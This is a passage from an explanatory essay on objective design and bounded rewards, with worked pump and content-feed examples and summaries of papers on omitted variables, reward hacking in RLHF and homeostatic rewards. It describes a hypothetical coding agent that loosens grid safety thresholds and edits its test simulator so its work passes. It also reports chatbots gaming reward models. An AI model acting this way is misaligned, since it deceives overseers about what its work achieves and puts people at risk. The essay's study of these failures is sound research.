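| Walker2d | 333 | 295.8 ± 61.1 | 313.3 ± 18.0 |
| Ant | 465 | 466.6 ± 109.8 | 448.5 ± 8.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515.3 ± 294.2 | 431.8 ± 15.9 |

The baseline exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, with a very wide spread. The early penalty used 94 to 96 percent of the budget and earned more on average. The formula predicts this small, steady slack. The penalty is a logarithm of the slack, as in an interior-point method, but its weight stays fixed instead of shrinking to zero. For the one-state pump, a weight of 0.1 would put the optimum at a cost of 1.925.

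The largest of these comparisons is in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which used nine tasks, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Its method adds a correction whenever the agent breaks the limit, and makes the correction gentler where the cost is very sensitive to the policy, to avoid overshooting. A standard price-based method ended with costs between 22.0 and 30.5, over the limit on four tasks. After a violation, it took an average of 5.1 to 26.3 epochs (of 20,000 simulated steps each) to get back under the limit, depending on the task. The new method took 2.3 to 8.2 epochs and was faster on every task, but it had fewer violations on only seven.

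The new method's final costs were all below the limit of 25. Five were between 23.4 and 24.5, and the other four were between 4.8 and 18.0. On the Hopper task, it finished with a cost of 7.1 and a reward of about 1,690, while a price-based method with a better controller finished with a cost of 21.4 and a reward of about 1,580. The difference in reward is well within the noise. If every unconstrained optimum on Hopper exceeds the limit, the theorem implies that a policy this far below it is not optimal. But an agent that improves its policy only in small steps may have little use for the extra budget.

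Some methods build the slack into the objective, intentionally or not. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty that rises in proportion to any excess cost and becomes, below the limit, a small bonus that levels off at α. They state that a large enough penalty factor does not change the constrained problem's solution, but the one-state pump is a counterexample. With a penalty factor of 4, three times the multiplier, the new objective peaks at a cost of 1.45 for α = 0.5 and 1.89 for α = 0.1, not at 2. Their experiments fit this calculation. On two running tasks, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, while α = 0.5 kept to the limit much better. Such violations are expected when a noisy agent aims for a point just inside the limit.

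Fan and colleagues instead designed an update in which one part of each step raises reward while leaving the cost unchanged to first order, and the other moves the cost toward the limit from either side. They tested it on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards. Two earlier methods settled well below the limit, while the new one stayed close to it and earned the most reward. This result covers one task and two baselines, and they don't claim a general ranking. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests on a similar task, nine other methods finished with costs from 22.0 to 30.8 against a limit of 25. So where a trained agent ends up relative to the limit depends a good deal on the training method, even when the objective and the limit are the same.

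An update that always moves to the limit is also wrong for a problem whose best policy has slack. For the pump with an entropy bonus at temperature 4 and a limit of 3.5, moving from the softmax policy to the limit would lower the objective from 11.25 to 11.14. The multiplier at the limit would be about −0.8, and a negative multiplier violates the KKT conditions. Fan and colleagues prove that their update satisfies those conditions only if it converges to a local optimum of the original problem.

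## What happens to the things an objective does not mention?

Most of the plant's objectives so far have depended on both flow rates, but real objectives leave things out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes n variables when its objective depends on only some of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if we care about one of those variables, we may badly dislike the result. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

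The word "often" is needed because an objective can leave a variable it does not mention undetermined. Suppose the plant's objective is x alone. Under the original limits, every point with x = 6 and y between 0 and 4 is optimal. If the engineers remove the limit x ≤ 6, the only optimum is (10, 0), with the second pump off. Now suppose that cooling water from a river, w, can range from 0 to 5 and raises the total-flow limit to 10 + w. The optimum is then x = 15, y = 0 and w = 5. The objective mentions neither y nor w, but y goes to its minimum because it uses flow that could go to x, and w goes to its maximum because it allows a larger x.

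### Edge instantiation

In the 2016 wiki article *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky writes that he expects most objectives people might write down or teach to an advanced AI system to have their maximum at an edge of the solution space that looks to us like a "weird extreme". His example is an artificial sorcerer's apprentice whose job is to fill a cauldron. If its objective increases with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than 4, so it floods the workplace.

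He also argues that excluding one extreme moves the maximum to another. If the designer forbids the apprentice to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the apprentice uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which flood the workplace. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes the same pattern for penalties. After a designer penalizes one bad option, the option the objective ranks next is often similar and still bad.

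Suppose the plant's engineers forbid every point less than 1 away from (6, 4), the best point for 3x + 2y. The new best point is about (5.29, 4.71), which is on both the total-flow limit and the edge of the forbidden disk. As with the notch earlier, the optimum of a linear objective stays on the boundary of what remains. An objective with an interior peak also has its optimum on the boundary if the exclusion covers the peak. If the peak is at (3, 4) and the engineers forbid a disk of radius 1 around it, every point on the disk's edge is optimal.

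A boundary point need not be weird, though. Running the plant at (6, 4) is ordinary. Yudkowsky's claim, which he presents as a hypothesis, is about which solutions people would find strange or harmful. Whether an extreme solution is harmful depends on what the objective left out and what the optimizer can reach.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a less fanciful hypothetical example. A coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which start when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so the code still passes. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

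Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound is high when even a capable agent could rarely bring about any particular outcome, since the objective must then identify many fallback outcomes that are also safe. The basic proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This makes the designer's job look harder than it is, because a ban on editing the simulator would rule out many outcomes at once. A second version lets outcomes within known groups share a value, but still assumes that the groups are independent of each other.

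### A shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which every omitted variable does go to an extreme. In its model, L attributes s₁, …, s_L describe the world, and each has a lower bound. The true objective U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so people want more of each. The attributes share a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more of the resource.

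The designer gives the optimizer a proxy objective, which stands in for U but depends on only J of the L attributes. It is continuous and strictly increasing in those J. The optimizer moves through feasible states, and its proxy value approaches the highest attainable one. Theorem 1 in the paper is that if this path converges to a state s*, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction:

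1. Suppose some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound at s*.
2. Lower it slightly. The proxy does not change, but C falls, so the resource constraint now has slack.
3. Spend some of that slack on a mentioned attribute. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase is feasible.
4. The increase raises the proxy, so s* did not have the highest proxy value after all.

Step 2 fails for the plant with the objective x and the limit x ≤ 6, because lowering y creates no slack in that limit.

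Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is their sum, and the resource constraint limits the sum of their squares to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

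Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. With the two unmentioned attributes at zero, the proxy is largest when the other two are equal, at √50 ≈ 7.07 each, which gives a total of 14.1. If the proxy had included all four attributes, each would be 5 and the total would be 20.

The true objective can rise before it falls. The table shows one possible path that starts where diversity and well-being are high.

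| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5.00 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.00 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first step uses up slack in the resource constraint and harms nothing. After that, each gain in the proxy reduces the unmentioned attributes, and the loss per unit of gain keeps growing. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the true total by 1.86. A rule that kept diversity and well-being at 1 or more would therefore lower the proxy very little, but someone would have to know that those two attributes needed a rule.

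### How bad is the minimum?

Theorem 1 shows where the unmentioned attributes end up, but not that anyone is worse off as a result, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note. If the feed's constraint were that the four attributes add up to at most 20, optimizing the proxy would still push two of them to zero, but the total would still be 20.

Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as we like. For each level u, take the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the lower bounds, and have a true value of at least u. If this set is closed and bounded for every u, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, a low enough lower bound on an unmentioned attribute makes the true value end at u or below. The converse also holds.

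*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The true objective is x + y, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can be negative. The proxy is x alone, so its optimum is at about (4.25, 0). If y could fall to −10, the proxy's optimum would be at y = −10, where x is only slightly higher, at 4.32, but the true value drops from 4.25 to about −5.7.

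Neth argues that the condition in Theorem 2 is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it only implies harm if the lower bounds are low enough. With the bounds at zero, optimizing the proxy lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes any true objective that has a floor. Passing x + y through the logistic function changes neither how it ranks states nor where the optimizer ends up, but the condition then fails. Both objections to Theorem 2's scope seem right to me, and neither affects Theorem 1.

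The theorems also describe only where optimization ends. As Neth points out, they give no rate, so an optimizer that stops early may do no harm. On the path in the table, an optimizer that stopped at a proxy value of 10 would have been at the true optimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies within the model. First, the optimizer could hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The feed would then stop at the table's second row, with a total of 19.5. Second, the designer could keep revising the proxy. In one version, each round's proxy covers only the attribute where a unit of resource currently adds most to the true objective and the one where it adds least, while the others stay fixed. From the same starting point, four such rounds bring all four attributes to 5. Both remedies require the optimizer to leave alone things its objective doesn't mention, and Zhuang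 and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard when there are many such things and some are unknown.

### Partial credit and wrong weights

An objective may also give an attribute some weight, but too little. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. A share λ of the agent's behavior follows the evaluation, and the remaining 1 − λ follows what the designer wants. An unmeasured dimension with true weight w therefore has a weight of only (1 − λ)w in the agent's choices. They prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they should and, under further conditions, get less. The result adapts a 1991 theorem by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about employees who neglect tasks that are hard to measure.

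Suppose there is a budget of 10 units of effort to divide between two dimensions with equal true weights, but only one is measured. The evaluators give the measured dimension its correct weight, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each dimension gets 5 units.

| λ | Effort on the measured dimension | Effort on the unmeasured dimension | Loss of true quality |
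|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.52 | 4.48 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 9.975 | 0.025 | 26% |

The square root satisfies the Inada conditions, so the unmeasured dimension always gets some effort. If quality is ln(1 + effort), it gets none once λ exceeds about 0.91. Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion a structural equilibrium that no alignment method removes. That is true in their model, but the first row shows that an unavoidable distortion can be very small.

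An objective can mention everything people care about and still lead to a bad outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that are strictly increasing in every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that when the feasible set is bounded, for every point on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases, some proxy of this kind leads to it. The worst outcome these proxies can produce is therefore the frontier point that people like least.

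For the feed, that is a state with one attribute at 10 and the others at zero, for a total of 10. Even a simple weighted sum can come close. With weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the best point is about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), and its total of 12.8 is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that ignored two attributes. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, and that how likely training is to produce one is an open question.

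### A proxy with an interior peak

Theorem 1 assumes that the proxy always increases with each attribute it mentions. Suppose the feed's designers replace the proxy with −(A − 3)² − (B − 3)², where A is revenue and B is engagement quality. At A = B = 3, step 4 of the proof fails because cutting diversity and spending the freed resource on revenue would lower the proxy.

The unmentioned attributes can now stay high, but nothing in the objective keeps them there. The two targets use 18 of the 100 units of resource, and diversity and well-being can take any values whose squares add to 82 or less. From the starting point in the table, an optimizer that changes only revenue and engagement ends with a total of 18. One that lets diversity and well-being fall to zero reaches the same proxy value but a total of 6, much worse than the 14.1 under the original proxy.

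When several points are equally good under the objective, a small reward for slack can select the wrong one. For the plant's capped objective, subtracting a small multiple of total flow selected the optimal point with the most slack. If the feed's designers similarly subtract 0.001 times the resource used, diversity and well-being go to zero, because they use the resource but add nothing to the objective. The resource constraint then has a slack of about 82, so the optimum is far from the limit the designers were watching, and the total is about 6.

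### A moderate target in an uncertain world

The case for moderate targets looks stronger when the target is easy to reach and nothing competes with it. Suppose the plant's target is 15 drums a day, which it already fills on average. Its objective is −E(v − 15)², where v is the number of drums it fills in a day and E is the average over chance events. This objective peaks at v = 15, which is an ordinary value for the plant.

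Let m be the average of v. Then v − 15 = (v − m) + (m − 15). When we square this and take the average, the cross term vanishes because v − m averages zero, which leaves

−E(v − 15)² = −Var(v) − (m − 15)².

The first term is the variance of v, and lower is always better. The second is the squared bias, which is zero when the plant fills 15 drums on average. A target for v therefore also favors reducing its variance as far as possible.

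Suppose the variance is 4/(1 + r), where r is the effort put into preventing disruptions, from 0 to 10. The effort might consist of spare pumps, larger stocks or tighter control over suppliers. If it is free, the objective is −4/(1 + r), whose slope, 4/(1 + r)², is positive for every r, so the optimum is the upper limit, r = 10. If the limit were 1,000, the optimum would be 1,000.

If each unit of effort subtracts c from the objective, the slope is zero where 4/(1 + r)² = c. When c = 0.25, this gives (1 + r)² = 16, so r = 3.

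| Price per unit of effort | Best effort | Variance of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, the limit | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 10, the limit | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

The average is 15 drums in every row. An engineer who looked only at average output could not tell whether the plant was using no effort or all the effort available.

### Pass or fail

The designer might give up on the exact target and accept any result that is good enough. Yudkowsky considers an apprentice whose objective is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. No outcome can score more than 1, so a flood is no better than a full cauldron. But when the outcome is uncertain, the average of this objective is the probability of success. The apprentice can raise that probability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building helpers that refill the cauldron repeatedly, in case one breaks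 down or something removes the water.

If each further safeguard cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was, the first raises the probability of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. These gains shrink but never reach zero, so the probability of success is a saturating objective. The apprentice does best to build as many safeguards as it can, unless the objective also subtracts something for each one. If it subtracts 0.0001, the best number is one. Without such a penalty, adding safeguards stops helping only if some plan succeeds with certainty, or if the designer caps the probability that counts.

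A satisficer, which accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, doesn't have to flood the room. Yudkowsky objects that flooding also passes the test. If another part of the system ranks the passing plans by something else, such as how little disk space they need, the extreme plan may rank first.

A penalty on effort also limits only the kind of effort it covers. Suppose the drum-filling plant can also prevent disruptions by keeping its staff on call for q unpaid hours a week, up to 10. The variance is now 4/(1 + r + q). The objective includes a penalty of 0.25 per unit of r but has no term for q. The best choice is q = 10 and r = 0, because with q at 10 the first unit of r would reduce the variance by only about 0.03, less than its penalty. Without the on-call hours, the best r was 3. Now the staff bear all the effort, and the plant still fills an average of 15 drums a day.

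## Do bounded rewards restrain systems that are trained on them?

A ceiling on an objective does not by itself move the optimum off the boundary. But a trained system rarely reaches the exact optimum, because training changes it in small steps, follows a noisy signal, and stops when the training budget runs out. A bounded reward might therefore help in practice even where it leaves the optimum unchanged, or fail even where the optimum is good. Experiments have found examples of both.

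### A sigmoid on the reward model

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. The chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well. The score is a proxy objective, and training can exploit its flaws. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas. It described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never made the comparison. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while real quality falls.

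Fu and colleagues argue that the reward used in training should be bounded, and that it should rise fast at first and then level off. Very high scores are unreliable, they say, and large rewards make it hard to train the critic, a second network that predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. The critic's errors then lead to overly large changes in the chatbot. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function from earlier and r_ref is the score of a response from the model as it was before this stage of training. At the start, r is close to r_ref, where the logistic function has its steepest slope, 1/4. When r exceeds r_ref by 5, the slope is only about 0.007. Under the usual model of human comparisons, this reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response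 to the reference.

They trained a small Google model, Gemma2-2B, on about 33,000 examples with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model judged how often its responses beat those of the starting model. With the raw score as the reward, the score kept rising while this win rate fell. Several changes helped:

- Raising the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score and raised the win rate.
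- Lowering a ceiling on the reward, such as min(r, 5), had a similar effect.
- Sigmoid-like shapes gave higher win rates when r_ref was subtracted first than when it was not.

A bound alone did not prevent reward hacking, though. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid, shifted to the right, whose slope at the start of training is only about 0.0004. The win rate stayed low early on, and reward hacking followed later. The table compares six rewards after one pass through the training data. The win rates are adjusted for response length and measured against the starting model on a standard set of instructions, so 50 percent means no change.

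| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| raw score | 0.1% |
| score measured in standard deviations from its running mean | 0.03% |
| score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| logarithm of a centered sigmoid | 47.6% |
| centered sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the limits move. As scores rise, so does their running mean, and the ceiling rises with it.

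The rescaled score did almost as well as PAR even though it never levels off. Rescaling divides the score by its range, which under a KL penalty has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the penalty by that range. Much of the benefit in this test may therefore have come from weakening the reward relative to the penalty. The sigmoid's shape seems to matter more in longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rate declined with rescaling but stayed high with PAR.

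### Why the shape matters when the ranking does not

The sigmoid is increasing, so it ranks the responses to a given prompt in the same order as the raw score. It can still change the result of training because the training objective includes a KL penalty. As with the pump, the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to π′e^(u/τ), where π′ now comes from the starting model, u is the reward and τ is the KL coefficient. The probabilities therefore depend on how much the rewards differ, which the sigmoid changes, as well as on their order.

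*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with τ = 1. Suppose people would prefer a first response to a good reference response 99 percent of the time, and a second response to the same reference 99.9 percent of the time. A person would see little difference between the two, but training on the raw score multiplies the odds in favor of the second by about 10. With the logarithm of a centered sigmoid as the reward, the factor is only 1.01.

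The transformation also changes how several goals combine. Suppose one response beats its references 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so training on the raw scores favors neither response. Training on the transformed scores favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

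Wang and colleagues found that their transformation improved results over the raw score at every KL penalty strength they tried. Fu and colleagues found that the same transformation did not prevent reward hacking in their comparison. These results show that the benefit depends on the setting, but they don't settle which shape is better, because the two tests used different models and data.

Much also depends on τ, which Fu and colleagues set to 0.005 in their main comparison. At that value, the raw score multiplies the odds in the 99 versus 99.9 percent example by about 10²⁰⁰, and PAR multiplies them by 6. But PAR would still multiply the odds of a response with a reward near 1 over one with a reward of 0.5 by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The exact optimum would therefore concentrate on the responses with the highest scores. These are the least trustworthy, since Fu and colleagues found that above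 about 0.8, the estimated preference no longer tracks judged quality well. The good win rates with PAR were measured on the policy PPO had reached after one or two passes through the data, so they don't show that the optimum itself is good.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that reward reshaping fails when optimization is too aggressive. It recommends combining reshaping with limits on how far the policy drifts.

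Part of PAR's benefit may come from the critic. Fu and colleagues prove that when every per-step reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A much tighter bound holds because the sigmoid reward arrives only once, at the end of a response, and a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4.

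Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the raw score on four base models and a different dataset. With PPO, training on the raw score eventually drove the win rate of Gemma2-9B to zero, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did about equally well with either reward. PAR helped less under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. On Llama3.1-8B, for example, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with the raw score and to about 62 percent with PAR. Fu and colleagues take this smaller benefit as support for the critic explanation. But GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, which can restore differences that the sigmoid had shrunk.

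PAR had a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage is that good performance lasts longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

### A reward that can pay at most 0.75

The sigmoid bounds the reward for each response. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a reward with a bound on the total over an episode. The reward is homeostatic, meaning that an agent gets it for bringing internal needs back toward a set level, as eating relieves hunger.

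The agent moves through small grid worlds. In DoorKey, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task earns a reward of up to 1, and slower solutions earn less. The homeostatic reward is meant to help the agent find a solution.

The agent has three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, and each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. Every need grows by a small amount g per step. Seeing a new view lowers the first need by 0.1, picking up an object lowers the second by up to 1, and operating a door does the same for the third. The sum of the squared needs is called the drive,

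D(h) = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and the reward at each step is the fall in drive, rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁). When the needs grow, the reward is negative. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

This sum telescopes, meaning that every term in the middle cancels. The drive is never negative, and it starts at 3 · 0.5² = 0.75, so no policy can earn more than 0.75. The same limit holds with a discount factor γ, because each intermediate Dₜ then has weights γᵗ and −γᵗ⁻¹, which leaves −(1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Dₜ, and this is never positive.

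Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start earns a reward of 0.75. Taking it again only recovers the negative reward the agent has received since then as its drive built up. The proof therefore still holds, and an episode in which the agent fails the task earns at most 0.75 in total.

Solving the task earns more. Suppose the shortest solution takes 17 steps, the needs grow by 1/160 per step, and the agent presses reset once, just before the final step. Without discounting, the homeostatic reward is almost exactly 0.75 and the task reward is 1 − 0.9 · 18/640, or about 0.97, for a total of about 1.72. The best policy in this example uses the reset and still finishes the task.

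### Relieved needs and a locked door

The agents trained with the reset action almost never learned the task. In the table, a training run counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of the run. "Normalization" means rescaling the training signal within each small batch of experience, a common option in PPO.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
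|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. With normalization on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved it in 11 of 20 runs, so a helpful signal became worse than no signal once the agent could satisfy it directly.

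PPO produced this outcome even though other policies would have done much better under its own objective. Metoyer computed what solving would earn on 200 layouts of each task. In DoorKey, the best solving route he tried earned at least 1.46 on every layout after discounting, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. These routes assume that the whole grid is visible, whereas the agent sees only a 7 by 7 square of cells. But agents with the same limited view learned to solve the task when there was no reset. At the slower growth rate with normalization on, they almost never used the action that would have been the reset, so the same policies would have worked with the reset available and earned well over 0.75.

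The agents' policies stayed close to random, and at the slower growth rate they pressed the reset less often than chance, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to press it. Metoyer suggests that a random agent presses the reset about once every seven steps, which already keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75. The remaining signal mostly concerns when to press, and it drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, usually early in training. Metoyer did not test this explanation or vary PPO's bonus for random behavior, which could matter a great deal.

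A price on the reset solved the problem. The table shows DoorKey at the slower growth rate with normalization on.

| Cost per press | Solved | Median episode length near the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps |

A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the total penalty is 9.1, twelve times the maximum homeostatic reward. On a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, which is below the 0.1 used here. Before running the experiment, Metoyer predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1.

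In DoorKey with normalization on, some agents also failed without using the reset. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, which relieved the need to grasp while the other two needs grew. This explains the nine unsolved runs at the faster growth rate. The strategy was poor even by the homeostatic reward alone. In tests with still faster growth, such agents lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode. In KeyCorridor, the habit appeared early in training and then mostly disappeared.

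These experiments cover two small tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO, so we can't infer from them how often bounded rewards fail elsewhere. They do show that a proof about the optimum doesn't establish what training will produce.

### Keeping a level within range

Metoyer cites benchmarks that Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö proposed for testing homeostatic and bounded objectives. The current version, *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), places an agent on a small grid with food. One task rewards eating without limit. Another also penalizes the agent when its food level is too low or too high, and a third adds a separate level for drink. The paper's table compares random actions, the best of nine versions of standard learning algorithms (each trained for about a million steps), the language model GPT-4o-mini, and simple rules written by hand.

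| Task | Random | Best learning algorithm | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food level within range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink levels within range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

When more was always better, the language model, GPT-4o-mini, and the three versions of the DQN learning algorithm did about as well as the handwritten rules, while the other six versions scored less than half as much. When the best level was in the middle, the language model and all nine versions did about as badly as random actions. The handwritten rules did much better, so the objective can't explain the low scores. But the averages don't separate eating too much from eating too little, and GPT-4o-mini had only one trial per task.

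Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and gave language models only numbers. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level that also changed at random. The prompt listed the model's past choices and their rewards. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, in ten trials each. The models read their rewards but did not train on them, so these tests show how well a model can follow a bounded objective but give little evidence about what training on one would do.

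With one level to control, both models mostly kept it near its target. With two independent levels, both models sometimes did well for dozens of steps and then pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept raising the amount it added to one level. At step 99 it added 325, which left that level 10,984 above its target. The model earned 325 for consumption on that step and lost 109,840 for excess. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, or may fall back on maximizing a single quantity, but did not test either explanation. They also selected their examples by hand and gave no overall failure rates.

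In another of their tasks, which had no target, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals. Each total had logarithmic returns, and the model lost reward when the totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total from step 11 onward, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By then, 10 more units were worth about 0.9 in the first total and 6.3 in the second. An explicit hint about balance helped, but similar failures still occurred. The best policy for this task also uses all 10 units at every step, because both totals remain worth increasing.

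## What can go wrong when the optimum sits on the limit of a verified safe set?

Running at the limit is no cause for worry if the engineers' proof covers every point with x + y ≤ 10, including the boundary, and their model of the plant errs only on the cautious side. Both (6, 4) and (3, 4) then meet the safety specification. The slack at (3, 4) may have other uses, but the specification doesn't require it.

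*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a blog post defending Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, argues that a cautious model doesn't have to be exact. A model is sound if everything it implies about the system is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. Safety requires only soundness. For example, a model can correctly imply that a temperature is below 50 without predicting its exact value. If the plant's engineers know only that the tank can take a total flow of at least 10 and perhaps as much as 12, a sound model uses 10 as the limit. A plan with a total flow of 10 is then safe wherever in that range the true limit lies.

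But Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this caution only where it is feasible, and a plan on the limit may use up all the risk the specification permits.

The argument fails if a stated limit is in the wrong place, if the specification omits a limit, or if the model mispredicts what the plant will do. Slack protects well against a misplaced limit, but it helps with a missing limit or a wrong model only by luck or by giving more time to react.

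### A limit in the wrong place

Suppose 10 is the engineers' best estimate of the total-flow limit rather than a cautious bound, and the true limit is 10 plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A plan with a total flow of 10 exceeds the true limit whenever the error is negative, which is half the time. The plan (3, 4) has a total flow of 7, so it exceeds the limit only if the error is below −3, which is six standard deviations below the mean.

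| Total flow | Chance of breaking the true limit | Best value of 3x + 2y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 26 |
| 9.5 | 1 in 6 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 in 44 | 24 |
| 8.5 | 1 in 740 | 23 |
| 8 | 1 in 32,000 | 22 |
| 7 | 1 in a billion | 20 |

"Half the time" means in half of such plants, not during half of one plant's hours. The error in the limit doesn't change from hour to hour, so a plant running at 10 either always breaks its true limit or never does, and averaging over a long run gives no protection.

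The last rows of the table also depend heavily on the assumption that the error is normally distributed. Suppose the error has the same standard deviation but follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are much more common. The plan at 7 then breaks the limit about once in 1,000 cases instead of once in a billion. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, recommend margins based on standard deviations only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and very large ones are rare.

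### Choosing the most generous estimate

An optimizer can make errors in the limits worse by favoring options whose limits are set too high. Suppose the engineers have ten equally good plans for routing the pipes, and each can actually carry a total flow of 10. The stated limit for each plan is 10 plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An optimizer that maximizes flow picks the plan with the largest stated limit. The largest of ten such errors averages 0.77, so the chosen plan's stated limit is too high by that much on average, even though no single estimate is biased.

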